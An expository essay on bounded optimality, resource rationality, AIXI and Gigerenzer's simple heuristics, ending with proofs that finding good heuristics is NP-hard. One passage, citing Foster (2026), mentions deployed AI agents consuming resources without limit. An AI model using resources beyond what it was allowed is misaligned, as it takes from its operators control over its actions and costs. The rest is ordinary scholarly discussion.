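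A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules, so a bounded-optimal chess program for that machine exists. Russell and Subramanian said they could not yet identify it. The definition sets a standard that some program is certain to meet, but it doesn't provide a way to find that program.

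The standard also permits individual mistakes. A bounded-optimal program may play a bad move that ten more seconds would have prevented, if routinely taking those ten seconds would lose more games than it saved. Russell and Subramanian compare this to the change in ethics from judging single acts to judging general rules of conduct.

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster processor can make a different program the best. They therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every complexity n greater than n₀,

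V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**).

V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. A machine faster by a constant factor is enough to make the program at least as good as any other in the worst case, however complex the environment becomes.

In the travelling salesman problem, measuring every tour of 20 cities takes about 150 million times as many steps as the Held–Karp method. For 60 cities, it takes more than 10⁵⁸ times as many. No fixed k covers a gap that keeps growing, so measuring every tour fails the test if utility depends on speed. A program that is only three times slower than the best one passes. The definition allows k to be any size, though, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous k would make the property worthless.

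### Choosing a method under time pressure

They could prove results for agents that choose among ready-made procedures, each with a known running time and a known average quality. Suppose one heuristic gives an answer of quality 80 in 1 second, and another gives an answer of quality 90 in 10 seconds. If each second reduces an answer's value by c, the first is worth 80 − c and the second 90 − 10c. The slower one is better only if 9c is less than 10, so c must be below 10/9, or about 1.11. In general, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest quality after the deduction for time.

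If an agent has a fixed deadline and gains nothing by finishing early, it should run the best procedure that finishes in time. It should use the quick heuristic if it has 5 seconds and the slow one if it has 15.

Suppose the deadline is uncertain and equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 20 seconds. When it arrives, the agent gets a signal and hands in the best answer it has, scoring zero if it has none.

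| Program | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Slow heuristic only | 45 |
| Quick heuristic only | 76 |
| Quick heuristic, then slow | 80.5 |

The sequence wins although the first second of work contributes nothing to the better answer. That second is cheap insurance.

Russell and Subramanian simulated the same effect in a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes and must finish each one before the next arrives. The program could choose from 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived at random, about one every ten seconds, the best sequence of networks scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network on the same hardware. When the intervals were less regular, the sequence's score barely fell and its lead over the single network grew. The simulation used an assumed formula for accuracy, so the 7 per cent figure would not carry over to a real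 sorting office, but the reason for the gain should still apply.

An anytime algorithm gives this insurance within a single procedure. It finds a usable answer early, improves it while it runs, and can be interrupted at any point. Helsgaun's program for the Korean bars worked much like this. Many game programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, keeping the latest finished result in case time runs out. Weighted A* becomes an anytime algorithm if it keeps searching after its first solution and reports each better one.

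The performance profile of an anytime algorithm is the quality of its answer as a function of running time. For example, an algorithm's answers might reach quality 50 after one second, 75 after two, 87.5 after three, 93.75 after four and about 96.9 after five. If each second of running time lowers the answer's value by 5, the agent should stop after four, because the fifth second adds only 3.1. The rule of stopping as soon as the next second would add less than it takes away works here because the gains shrink steadily. If an algorithm makes no progress for three seconds and then finds something much better, the rule stops it too early, for the same reason that the single-step agent never began.

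An agent loses surprisingly little by not knowing in advance how much time it will have. Russell and Subramanian take the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and run them in turn. Suppose a specialist program, built for the actual deadline, would answer after t seconds. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t together. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore always has an answer at least as good as the specialist's by time t. When each second of delay lowers the value of the answer by the same amount and no deadline ends the work, the combined program still needs to know when to stop, so they give it an aspiration level, calculated in advance, at which it stops.

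Ordinary computer systems do little to estimate the value of further computation. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) observes that an operating system imposes limits on a running program from outside and has no measure of the value of letting it continue. He considers the runaway resource use of some deployed AI agents a symptom of that gap. His paper argues for a research programme and does not test a remedy. Russell and Wefald estimated the missing quantity in their work on Othello.

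### Human heuristics as good bargains

Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths applied bounded optimality to people and called the result resource rationality, publishing the theory at length in 2020. Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his 2018 doctoral thesis, defines the resource-rational heuristic roughly as

h* = argmax ( E[utility of the result] − E[cost of time and mental resources] ), taken over the heuristics that the brain can execute.

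E is the average over the situations the person might be in. When the person is choosing among known strategies, the formula reduces to expected reward minus a penalty for the time taken, which is the same as Russell and Subramanian's rule.

In this approach, some well-known errors can be worth accepting because avoiding them would take too much time. In anchoring, people's estimates of a quantity lean towards a number they happened to have in mind just before. Lieder's model starts at that number and moves towards a better estimate by small adjustments, each of which takes time. In his simulations, the influence of the starting number had vanished after 250 adjustments. But the number of adjustments that minimised the combined loss from error and time was so small that the estimates still leaned towards the starting number.

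In *Humans*, a talk on the same research, Griffiths (2019) discusses why people overestimate the chance of rare disasters. His example is a person deciding whether to play Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, by mentally simulating the game. Simulating outcomes at their true frequency is unbiased, but dangerous if the person runs only a few simulations. Griffiths says it takes about 51 to be 99.9 per cent sure of refusing. (If a single imagined death is enough to refuse, 38 will do, and 51 give 99.99 per cent.) Another method needs fewer simulations. It simulates each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of its utility, whether good or bad. If death counts as −1,000 and survival as +1, about 199 simulations in 200 are of death, so one is usually enough. This method overrepresents extreme events, so someone who uses it will tend to think they are more common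 than they are.

Critics can fairly object that a theory like this explains too much, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some assumption about how time and effort trade off against accuracy. In Lieder's own procedure, researchers revise that assumption and the assumed mental machinery when the predictions fail. The best answer is a prediction made before the data are collected. The anchoring model implied that the bias should grow when time is penalised more heavily and shrink when errors are, and two experiments confirmed both. Lieder and colleagues also had a program search for the best strategy in a game of choosing among bets, where looking up each possible payoff cost the equivalent of one cent and the highest payoff was 25 cents. The program found a rule they had not known, which was to look only at the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that offers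 about 16 cents or more. In a later experiment, people used that rule very often in the settings where it was optimal. As in the house sale, both the satisficing rule and its aspiration level came from a calculation.

But Lieder estimates that, across several such games, people's decisions were at most 88 per cent as resource-rational as they could have been.

The theory is also useful for building AI systems. A machine that infers what people want from what they do will make mistakes if it assumes that they always choose perfectly. It would conclude that a chess player who overlooked a checkmate wanted to lose. Griffiths gives the example of people's failure to cure cancer, which reflects the limits of what they can compute, not what they care about. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, note that recent proposals for aligning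 AI systems with human wishes have adopted resource rationality for this reason. They offer a mathematical model that includes the agent's mental limits in the decision problem.

### Who decides how to decide?

An agent that weighs the value of each computation uses computation to do the weighing. Deciding whether the weighing is worthwhile takes more computation, and so does deciding whether to make that decision. If every level of thought needs approval from a level above, the agent never acts.

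An agent can stop the regress by using an estimate that takes little computation and that it never questions. Russell and Wefald's program, for example, applied a fixed formula to each search step without checking whether another formula would work better. The formula was sometimes wrong, for the reason given earlier, but it took little computation and the program still won at Othello. An agent can do better with a good rough rule than with a perfect rule that takes more computation than it has available.

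The other solution is to decide how to allocate effort before the agent acts, during design or training. Suppose that working out a better allocation takes 1,000 units of computation and saves 1 unit per decision. This is wasteful for a single decision, but after a thousand decisions it has saved as much computation as it used. Bounded optimality relies on this solution because its standard is the best program across a range of situations, not the best deliberation in each. An agent can also learn how to allocate effort instead of relying on a designer. Lieder and Griffiths had people practise tasks in which they at first thought too little or too much, and both groups moved in the right direction with experience.

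Russell and Subramanian proved a bound for the learned case. If each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and the agent's estimate of each procedure's quality is off by at most ε_q, then the program the agent assembles from them falls short of the best possible by at most ε + 2ε_q. The proof covers separate, repeated decisions under conditions that don't change, a much simpler setting than a general-purpose agent faces.

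The computer scientist Sanmay Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but sees two problems with it. First, the definition depends on which tasks the agent should expect, and there is no obvious way to choose them. The tasks are clear for a machine that sorts letters, but a general-purpose agent is supposed to cope with tasks its designers didn't think of. Second, even when the tasks are fixed, designing the best program is intractable, as later work on resource-rational designs has proved. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell proposes starting with very restricted machines and environments and solving those completely. This is a sensible research strategy, but it doesn't solve the general case.

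Design and training therefore move the regress rather than eliminate it. Someone with more time does the work once, and many later decisions benefit. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how closely those decisions resemble the ones considered during design and training, and for today's language models that has to be determined by experiment.

### What more hardware would change

Of the two earlier heuristics, the quick one reaches quality 80 in 1 second and the slow one reaches 90 in 10. If each second of computation subtracts 2 from the result's value, the quick one is worth 78 and the slow one 70. On a machine ten times as fast, they are worth 79.8 and 88. The slow one becomes the better choice once the machine is more than 1.8 times as fast. In general, the best program for a larger machine is at least as good as the best for a smaller one, provided the larger machine can imitate the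 smaller. But it may be a quite different program, so an agent that keeps its old program on new hardware can waste most of the improvement. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would stay good over a fairly wide range of machine sizes, so designers would not have to start again with each new processor.

Marcus Hutter, a theorist of artificial intelligence, by contrast first defines an ideal agent, AIXI, as if computation were unlimited, and then approximates it. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes. It discards the programs that its experience contradicts and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−length in bits), so a program 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighting. No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm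 can determine what every program will output.

Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only agent programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. AIXItl uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any program within the same limits that passes this test. But running all the programs takes on the order of t·2^l steps per action, in addition to a very long initial search for proofs. If l were 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, and each program took a millisecond, one action would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. Doubling the hardware would allow l to increase by only one bit without increasing that time.

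AIXItl is thus optimal only in the sense that it matches rival programs that use t steps per action, while itself using 2^l times as many. In Russell and Subramanian's terms, it needs a k so large that the guarantee would be worthless. The defence is that AIXI was meant as a standard for comparing real systems, and a standard doesn't need to run efficiently.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that, even with unlimited computation, no agent can learn to do as well as possible in every computable environment if its shortfall from the best possible performance must shrink to zero and stay there. If only the average shortfall over time must shrink to zero, some agents can succeed, depending on how they weigh future rewards against present ones, but those agents are not computable. An agent must keep trying things to find out what its environment will do, and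 doing so can lower its performance.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, rejects the unbounded ideal. In *Intelligence under restriction*, he makes working with insufficient knowledge and resources part of his definition of intelligence. An intelligent system has finite hardware, must accept new tasks and surprising information at any time, and must work within time limits it doesn't set. By contrast, an ordinary algorithm that needs 3 seconds has no result to give after 2 seconds and doesn't improve its result if given 7. If a machine has a complete method for a problem and enough resources to run it, Wang would say it computes the answer without using intelligence.

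Shane Legg and Hutter had called it either superfluous or wrong to require that intelligence make efficient use of limited computation. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, however much computation that takes. They argue that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent, and that nobody would rank a rat that reasoned as well as a human above the human because its brain was smaller. The argument also counts against using bounded optimality as a scale of intelligence. A pocket calculator may be running the best possible program for its chip while a supercomputer runs a mediocre one, yet the supercomputer can do far more. Bounded optimality measures how well someone has designed an agent for its machine, so Legg and Hutter's measure is better for judging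 how much the agent can do.

Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, whichever kind deserves to be called intelligent, and that the first need not converge to the second as its resources grow. In Hutter's view, more hardware brings a general-purpose agent closer to the ideal. Wang holds that the agent can then handle more but still has the same problem, because an open world keeps producing tasks for which it has too little time and knowledge.

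Russell and Subramanian also suspect that designs that would be right with unlimited time are poor starting points for good limited ones, though they admit they can't prove it. The planning results are mixed evidence for this. On the Gripper tasks, FF is fast because it gives up optimality from the outset, but weighted A* is also fast there, and it differs from A* by only one number in a formula.

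## Simple rules that succeed by fitting their environment

In Russell and Subramanian's theory, a heuristic is worth using because it saves computation. Gerd Gigerenzer holds that a simple rule can also give better answers than a thorough calculation, even with unlimited computation, provided that the agent is short of information and the rule suits its environment. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, therefore reject the traditional view that heuristics save effort but are less accurate.

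Gigerenzer's group also distrusts the weighing of costs and benefits that resource rationality relies on. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, object that this weighing can itself take more knowledge and computation than a search without limits. (Russell and Wefald's fixed formula is a fair answer to this, but a fixed formula that nobody checks is itself a simple rule.)

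Todd and Gigerenzer open with a method for sorting heart-attack patients with at most three questions. If the patient's systolic blood pressure is below 91, the risk is high. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if their heart is beating abnormally fast. The doctor ignores every other measurement and how far the patient is from each threshold. Todd and Gigerenzer report that this method is nevertheless more accurate than some rather complex statistical ones. Animals use similar shortcuts. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that a peahen looks at only three or four peacocks and picks the one with the most eyespots.

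According to ecological rationality, a rule is rational only to the extent that it fits its environment, so researchers have to find out which rules work in which environments.

### Take-the-best

The group's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, decides which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two houses will sell for more. It relies on cues, which are yes-or-no facts that tend to go with a higher score. The validity of a cue is

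v = R / (R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the cue alone would have given in past comparisons. Only comparisons in which one thing had the cue and the other didn't count. If there were 20 of these and the cue pointed the right way in 18, its validity is 0.9. The heuristic has three steps.

1. Take the cue with the highest validity among those not yet tried.
2. If one option has the cue and the other doesn't, stop and choose the option that has it.
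3. Otherwise go back to the first step, and guess if no cues are left.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies it to homelessness in American cities. These are the three most valid cues for two of the cities, in order.

| Cue | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | no | no |
| Has fewer vacant homes than the median city | yes | no |
| Is warmer than the median city | no | yes |

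Rent control doesn't distinguish Chicago from New Orleans, so the heuristic moves on to vacant homes and chooses Chicago without checking temperature, which favors New Orleans. Chicago is the right answer, with 6,618 homeless people per million inhabitants against 2,671 in New Orleans. Between Chicago and New York, the heuristic stops at rent control, which only New York has, and wrongly chooses New York, where the figure is 5,024. Counting all six cues in the data would not have prevented this mistake, because New York has five of them and Chicago has four.

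Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published a much larger test in 1999. It covered 20 real-world problems, including house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates, each with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. Each method learned from one part of the data and then made predictions about the rest. The main competitor to take-the-best was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases and adds up the weighted cues. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option. A fourth method, Minimalist, works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages.

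| Method | Cues used | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the known cases best, but its accuracy drops nine points on new cases, while that of each simpler method drops four. On new cases, take-the-best is three points more accurate than regression and uses less than a third of the cues. The lead is small, and guessing would already get 50 per cent, but the result contradicts the assumption that using more information must help.

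But Gigerenzer and colleagues also report that a Bayesian network did better than take-the-best. The network estimates how the cues depend on one another, and in this case it took days of computing time. Take-the-best came within three percentage points of it on average, which is impressive for such a simple rule.

### Why a rigid rule can predict better

Regression did worse on new cases because of overfitting, which means treating accidents of the sample as if they were lasting patterns. Statisticians explain it by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

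expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the method's answers over many samples. Variance is how much the method's answer changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation in the data that no method could predict.

Suppose an agent has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and single measurements scatter around 10 with a variance of 16. A rigid rule that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4 however much data there is. The average of n measurements has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance, 16/n. With two measurements that error is 8, and the rigid rule does better. With four measurements the two methods have the same error, and with sixteen the average does much better, with an expected error of 1 compared with the rule's 4.

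Take-the-best is rigid in this sense because it uses the sample only to put the cues in order, and the most valid cues in one sample tend to be the most valid in the next. Regression estimates a weight for every cue and adjusts for the correlations between them, and a small sample can make all of these estimates inaccurate. Choosing the cue order that best fits a sample can also reduce accuracy on new cases. In a test with 83 German cities and nine cues, the order that gave the most correct answers for half of the cities did worse on the other half than the simple order by validity.

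The advantage should therefore shrink as data accumulate. Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price data in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* and found that take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases but worse after 100.

The structure of the environment matters as well as the amount of data. Suppose the best weights for three cues are 4, 2 and 1. The first cue outweighs the other two combined, so an agent that stops at the first cue reaches the same decision as one that adds up all three. Gigerenzer and colleagues call such an environment non-compensatory, and no weighted sum of the cues can beat take-the-best in it. Only 4 of the 20 problems had this structure. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker cues combined can outweigh the strongest, so take-the-best will sometimes stop too soon. When there are many cues, tallying improves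 because the errors of individual cues cancel out.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules would work against intelligent opponents, and thought that catching a liar was a different kind of problem from catching a ball. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that opponents are hard to predict, and that simple rules do best relative to complex ones when uncertainty is high. The standard solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which each player's choice is the best response to the others'. A player who follows it may not do best against someone who doesn't. A simpler rule is to assume that the opponent chooses at random and take the action with the highest average payoff.

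### Heuristics as extreme priors

The strongest reply to Gigerenzer accepts that simple rules can beat regression but denies that ignoring information is the reason. Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖².

X holds the cues for the known cases and y holds the outcomes, so the first term is the squared error on those cases. The second term penalises large weights. With θ at zero this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ keeps the weights closer to zero and makes them depend less on the sample. A Bayesian who expected small weights before seeing any data would do the same calculation, with a larger θ corresponding to a stronger expectation, or prior.

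Parpart and colleagues then assume that the agent already knows which way each cue points. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more alike. Weights of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, might become 0.011 and 0.010. Only the ratios between weights affect a choice between two options, so in the limit every cue counts equally and the model becomes tallying. Parpart and colleagues prove a corresponding result for take-the-best. Heuristics and regression are thus opposite ends of a scale, and an agent can choose a point in between.

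A prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 of Czerlinski's problems, at every training sample size. Regression beat tallying in these simulations because Parpart and colleagues gave both methods the direction of each cue, meaning whether it was positively or negatively related to the outcome. When the methods had to learn the directions from the sample, simpler methods could again predict better.

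In the estimation example, the agent can do better by blending the fixed answer of 12 with the average of the n measurements, giving the average a weight of n/(n + 4). The blend's expected squared error is about 2.7 with two measurements, 2 with four and 0.8 with sixteen, which is lower in each case than either method achieves alone.

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that minds "would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies", even if those strategies took no effort to compute. This is wrong as a general claim, since Parpart and colleagues found a method that uses all the information and outperforms heuristics on the same data that had made heuristics look good. But an agent with a small sample can still do better by ignoring information than by giving it too much weight. Parpart and colleagues also didn't account for how much computation each method needs, so a heuristic may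 still be the better choice when computation is limited.

The blend also requires knowledge, because the 4 in its formula depends on how far off the fixed answer is likely to be compared with the scatter of the measurements. Parpart and colleagues showed that a better strength of prior exists by plotting accuracy on test cases for each strength, but an agent would have to find that strength from its training data or know it in advance.

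Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, defend heuristics on other grounds. They object that Parpart and colleagues considered only basic heuristics on simplistic problems, where the possible states and outcomes are known, and that real agents often don't know what might happen. The point about real agents is reasonable, but Gigerenzer's group had used the same simplistic problems to make its case, so the objection weakens the evidence on both sides.

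### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

If every method depends on fitting its environment, a general-purpose agent may seem impossible, and people often cite the no-free-lunch theorem in support. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997. The learning version assumes that every possible assignment of outcomes to situations is equally likely. Under that assumption, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on situations they haven't seen. In the search version, all methods that never examine the same candidate twice do equally well on average across every possible function they might have to optimise.

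Three yes-or-no cues have eight possible combinations. Suppose an agent has seen the outcomes for six of them. The remaining two outcomes could be yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, or no and no. If these four possibilities are equally likely, any method of prediction gets one of the two outcomes right on average. This is true of take-the-best, of regression, and even of a method that always predicts the opposite of the pattern seen so far.

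The theorem does imply that no agent can learn without assuming something about its environment. But nearly all the assignments it averages over have no pattern, so experience would be useless in a world that followed one of them. If we write each assignment as a table of ones and zeros, fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the table.

Real environments have regularities, such as similar things often behaving alike and causes continuing to have the same effects. One method can beat another in every environment that shares such regularities, and a general-purpose agent needs to do well only in those. The no-free-lunch theorem assumes that all environments are equally likely, so it doesn't apply to Hutter's AIXI, which gives more weight to environments that short programs can generate. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer simple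 rules over complex ones, because they are equally useless under its assumption. It doesn't count computation, so it can't establish which methods an agent has enough computation to run.

### Choosing the right rule

An agent could carry many rules, each suited to a different kind of environment. It must then choose the right one, and the theorem applies to the rules and the method of choosing taken together. Todd, Fiddick and Krauss (2000), in *Ecological rationality and its contents*, suggest that an agent could choose by simple trial-and-error learning or by further heuristics. This answers critics who thought the choice would require the complex reasoning that heuristics are supposed to replace. They add that an agent needs fewer rules than one might think, because take-the-best works for any subject matter in which the cues have the right structure.

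People can learn to choose in this way, at least in a laboratory. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rieskamp and Otto asked participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants got no feedback on the first 24 pairs, and about 30 per cent of their choices were consistent with take-the-best. After that, they were told the correct answers. In one group, take-the-best was correct about 90 per cent of the time, and participants came to use it more. In the other group, a weighted sum of all the cues was correct about 90 per cent of the time, and participants came to use take-the-best less.

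These participants had a steady environment and feedback after each decision. A general-purpose agent often has neither, and the shortage of data that makes simple rules attractive also makes it hard to tell which rule is best. Suppose one rule is right 71 per cent of the time and another 68 per cent, and they disagree on a fifth of all cases. The agent needs nearly 900 cases before the expected difference is twice its standard error, the usual threshold for treating a difference as real. By then it may have enough data for regression. If the gap is 20 points and the rules disagree on two fifths of cases, 36 cases are enough. Trial and error can therefore eliminate much less accurate rules quickly, but it is slow to distinguish between rules of similar accuracy. The agent also needs a set of rules to choose from, and assembling a good set is a hard computational problem.

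Fu and Sridharan used simple heuristics in a household assistant that interprets vague commands, such as a request to bring "the fruit" or to switch "it" on. The assistant first rules out objects that can't be used to carry out the command. It scores the rest on how well they suit the current activity, how recently they came up, and how well they match the user's habits, then chooses the object with the highest weighted sum. In one example, the user has just asked the assistant to put a book on the table, and the assistant then hears only the words "Could you switch on". The lamp scores 0.42, ahead of the television at 0.24 and the microwave at 0.19, largely because this user tends to want a light on after handling something to read.

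Fu and Sridharan tested the assistant on 3,000 commands in a simulated home with 66 objects. When it had to choose without asking the user, it was right 62.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, was right 30.9 per cent of the time when given the same history of the user's behaviour. Its accuracy rose to 35.9 per cent when the assistant's filter first removed the impossible objects.

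This is better evidence that heuristics succeed by fitting their environment than that they succeed by ignoring information. The assistant's accuracy was only 26.4 per cent without the user's history, and it rose as Fu and Sridharan added more detail about the user's habits. They also built the test sessions from five people's accounts of their routines and kept each user's preferences consistent, so the simulated home was sure to contain the kind of regularity that the heuristics exploit.

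With a different user's history, the assistant's accuracy dropped to 16.0 per cent, well below its accuracy with no history. In normal use the assistant avoids this mistake because its designers tell it whose history to consult. The designers also chose the three scores and how to combine them. Fu and Sridharan eventually want an agent that can choose a suitable method for each new problem, from a set that includes both heuristics and language models, but they leave this to future work.

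## The objection that heuristics only move the hard work elsewhere

Take-the-best needs only a few comparisons to reach a decision, but someone or something first has to find out that it suits the problem. Finding a suitable heuristic may be intractable even when running it takes very little computation. Gigerenzer's group credits evolution and learning with finding suitable heuristics for people, and Lieder and Griffiths also believe that evolution has already found good methods for most human decisions. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and several colleagues object that nobody has shown how evolution or learning could do this.

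Gigerenzer and his colleagues mocked classical theories of rationality for assuming that people have the computing powers of a demon. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) reply in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that Gigerenzer's own theory also requires such powers. He holds that the mind has a stock of heuristics, which he calls the adaptive toolbox, and they argue that the process that is supposed to fit these heuristics to their environments would need them.

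### The adaptation problem

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, define the problem that evolution, learning or a designer would have to solve. The inputs are:

- a set S of situations, and a function p that gives the agent's representation of each one
- a set of actions, and a function m that scores what the agent does in each situation from 0 to 1
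- a class of possible designs for the agent, each with a cost
- a quality threshold v_min, which must be above 0, and a cost limit d_max.

The task is to find a design C in the class for which

(1/|S|) · Σ m(C(p(s)), s) ≥ v_min and cost(C) ≤ d_max,

where the sum runs over all situations s in S. If an agent faces four situations and its actions score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, its average is 0.625, so it passes with a threshold of 0.6 and fails with one of 0.7. The inputs describe the environment completely. Whoever solves this problem is short of computation only, not of information.

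Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by translating another NP-hard problem, Exact Cover by 3-Sets, into it. In that problem, you are given a list of items and a collection of triples of those items. The task is to decide whether some of the triples cover every item exactly once. For the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the first and last triples do. With 60 items and 200 triples, there are 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose the 20 triples a cover would need.

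A simplified translation turns the search for triples into a search for a heuristic. Each of the 60 items becomes a situation in which the agent should act, and each of the 200 triples becomes a cue that is present in just three of those situations. Another 60 situations have no cues, and in these the agent should do nothing. The agent may look at only 20 cues.

If a situation that calls for action has none of the agent's 20 cues, the agent can't tell it apart from the situations in which it should do nothing, so it will make a mistake in one or the other. A flawless rule therefore needs 20 cues that cover all 60 situations. Each cue appears in three of these situations, so the 20 cues have to cover each situation exactly once. A fast method for finding flawless rules could therefore be used to solve Exact Cover by 3-Sets, and through that every problem in NP.

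The number of possible toolboxes is enormous even in small environments. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, calculate that with ten actions and ten events that might serve as cues, there are 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes. With 100 events there are 2.9 × 10¹⁹⁸. They add that such numbers alone don't prove that the search is hard, since fast methods exist for searching some exponentially large spaces. Held–Karp and the shortcuts for Gripper show how much computation a clever method can save. The translation rules out a fast method here, provided P differs from NP.

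### Easy to run or easy to find

In the 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues apply the adaptation problem to four theories of the mind by changing the class of designs. The theories are the adaptive toolbox, resource rationality, classical utility maximisation and massive modularity, which holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, such as one for detecting cheats. Each module uses only a little of the available information, though together the modules may use all of it. They limit the number of modules, because otherwise the mind could be a huge table with a separate entry for every situation.

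| Theory | What the search has to find | Finding it | Running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive toolbox | simple rules that ignore most of the information | intractable | fast |
| Massive modularity | many specialised modules | intractable | fast |
| Resource rationality | a decision method within the cost limit | intractable | fast |
| Classical rationality | a program that compares every action | easy | intractable |

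The last row is surprising because a short, fixed program can go through every action and every situation the agent might be in, work out the expected utilities, and choose the best action. The program's length doesn't depend on the environment, so evolution or a designer would have little to search for. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three newer theories have no advantage over the classical one in explaining how rational action is feasible. The newer theories move the hard work from the mind, where the classical theory leaves it, to evolution.

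But this doesn't make the classical theory any more feasible than the heuristic one. Its program is easy to find only because the adaptation problem sets no limit on how long that program may run. An agent that is easy to design but takes longer than the age of the universe to choose an action is no more feasible than one that nobody can design. The classical program must also be able to evaluate every action in every situation, and the proof doesn't count the work of acquiring that ability.

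### Does settling for good enough help?

Finding a toolbox is NP-hard even if, as a follower of Simon would say, evolution needs only a satisfactory one and not the best. Rich and colleagues (2019) restate a result of Otworowska's group that this holds for any fixed threshold above zero, whether the toolbox has to choose a satisfactory action in all situations or in 1 per cent of them.

Even such a low standard can be hard to meet if the best possible agent barely reaches it. Suppose we add to the example with 60 items 1,080 situations in which the agent fails whatever it does. There are now 1,200 situations, and an agent can succeed in at most 120 of them, so it needs a flawless rule for the original 120 to reach a threshold of 10 per cent.

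The result is also limited to fixed thresholds, whereas most people who call a solution good enough probably mean something like a fraction of the best attainable score. In the original 120 situations, the agent could choose its cues greedily, each time taking the one that reaches the most situations not yet reached. By a standard theorem about covering problems, its 20 cues would reach at least 63 per cent as many situations as the best 20. If a flawless rule exists, the greedy rule is therefore right in at least 98 of the 120 situations, and finding it takes a few thousand steps. A problem can thus be NP-hard for every fixed threshold and still have fast methods that come reasonably close to the best. The theorem doesn't settle whether such methods exist for the full toolbox problem.

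Rich and colleagues do rule out several other ways around the problem in the 2019 paper. One is to consider only environments in which a suitable toolbox exists. If a fast method always found one in such environments, we could run it on any environment and check its output. A suitable toolbox would exist exactly when the output was good enough, so the method would also solve the general problem. The conditions under which good heuristics exist, which Gigerenzer's group has studied in detail, are therefore not enough to make those heuristics easy to find.

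Adapting the toolbox gradually doesn't avoid the hard work either. The toolbox might have started out in a very simple world and needed only a small adjustment whenever something changed. But if every such adjustment were easy, we could build up any environment from almost nothing, adding one event, action or situation at a time in a suitable order and adjusting the toolbox after each addition. A few thousand easy steps would then solve an NP-hard problem. The problem stays hard even when there are only two actions and exactly one is right in each situation, as in the example with 60 items.

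### Approximate inference is hard too

An agent that reasons with probabilities faces the same difficulty. In a Bayesian network, each uncertain fact has a probability that depends on certain other facts, and inference means working out how likely one fact is after observing others. Exact inference is NP-hard. Gigerenzer's group has argued against Bayesian theories of the mind on these grounds. In a passage that Rich and colleagues quote, the group added that approximate inference is NP-hard too, citing a 1993 result by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby.

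Dagum and Luby proved that it is NP-hard to estimate such probabilities with an error guaranteed to be below one half. An agent that always answers "50 per cent" is never off by more than one half, so guaranteeing any improvement on this uninformative answer is NP-hard.

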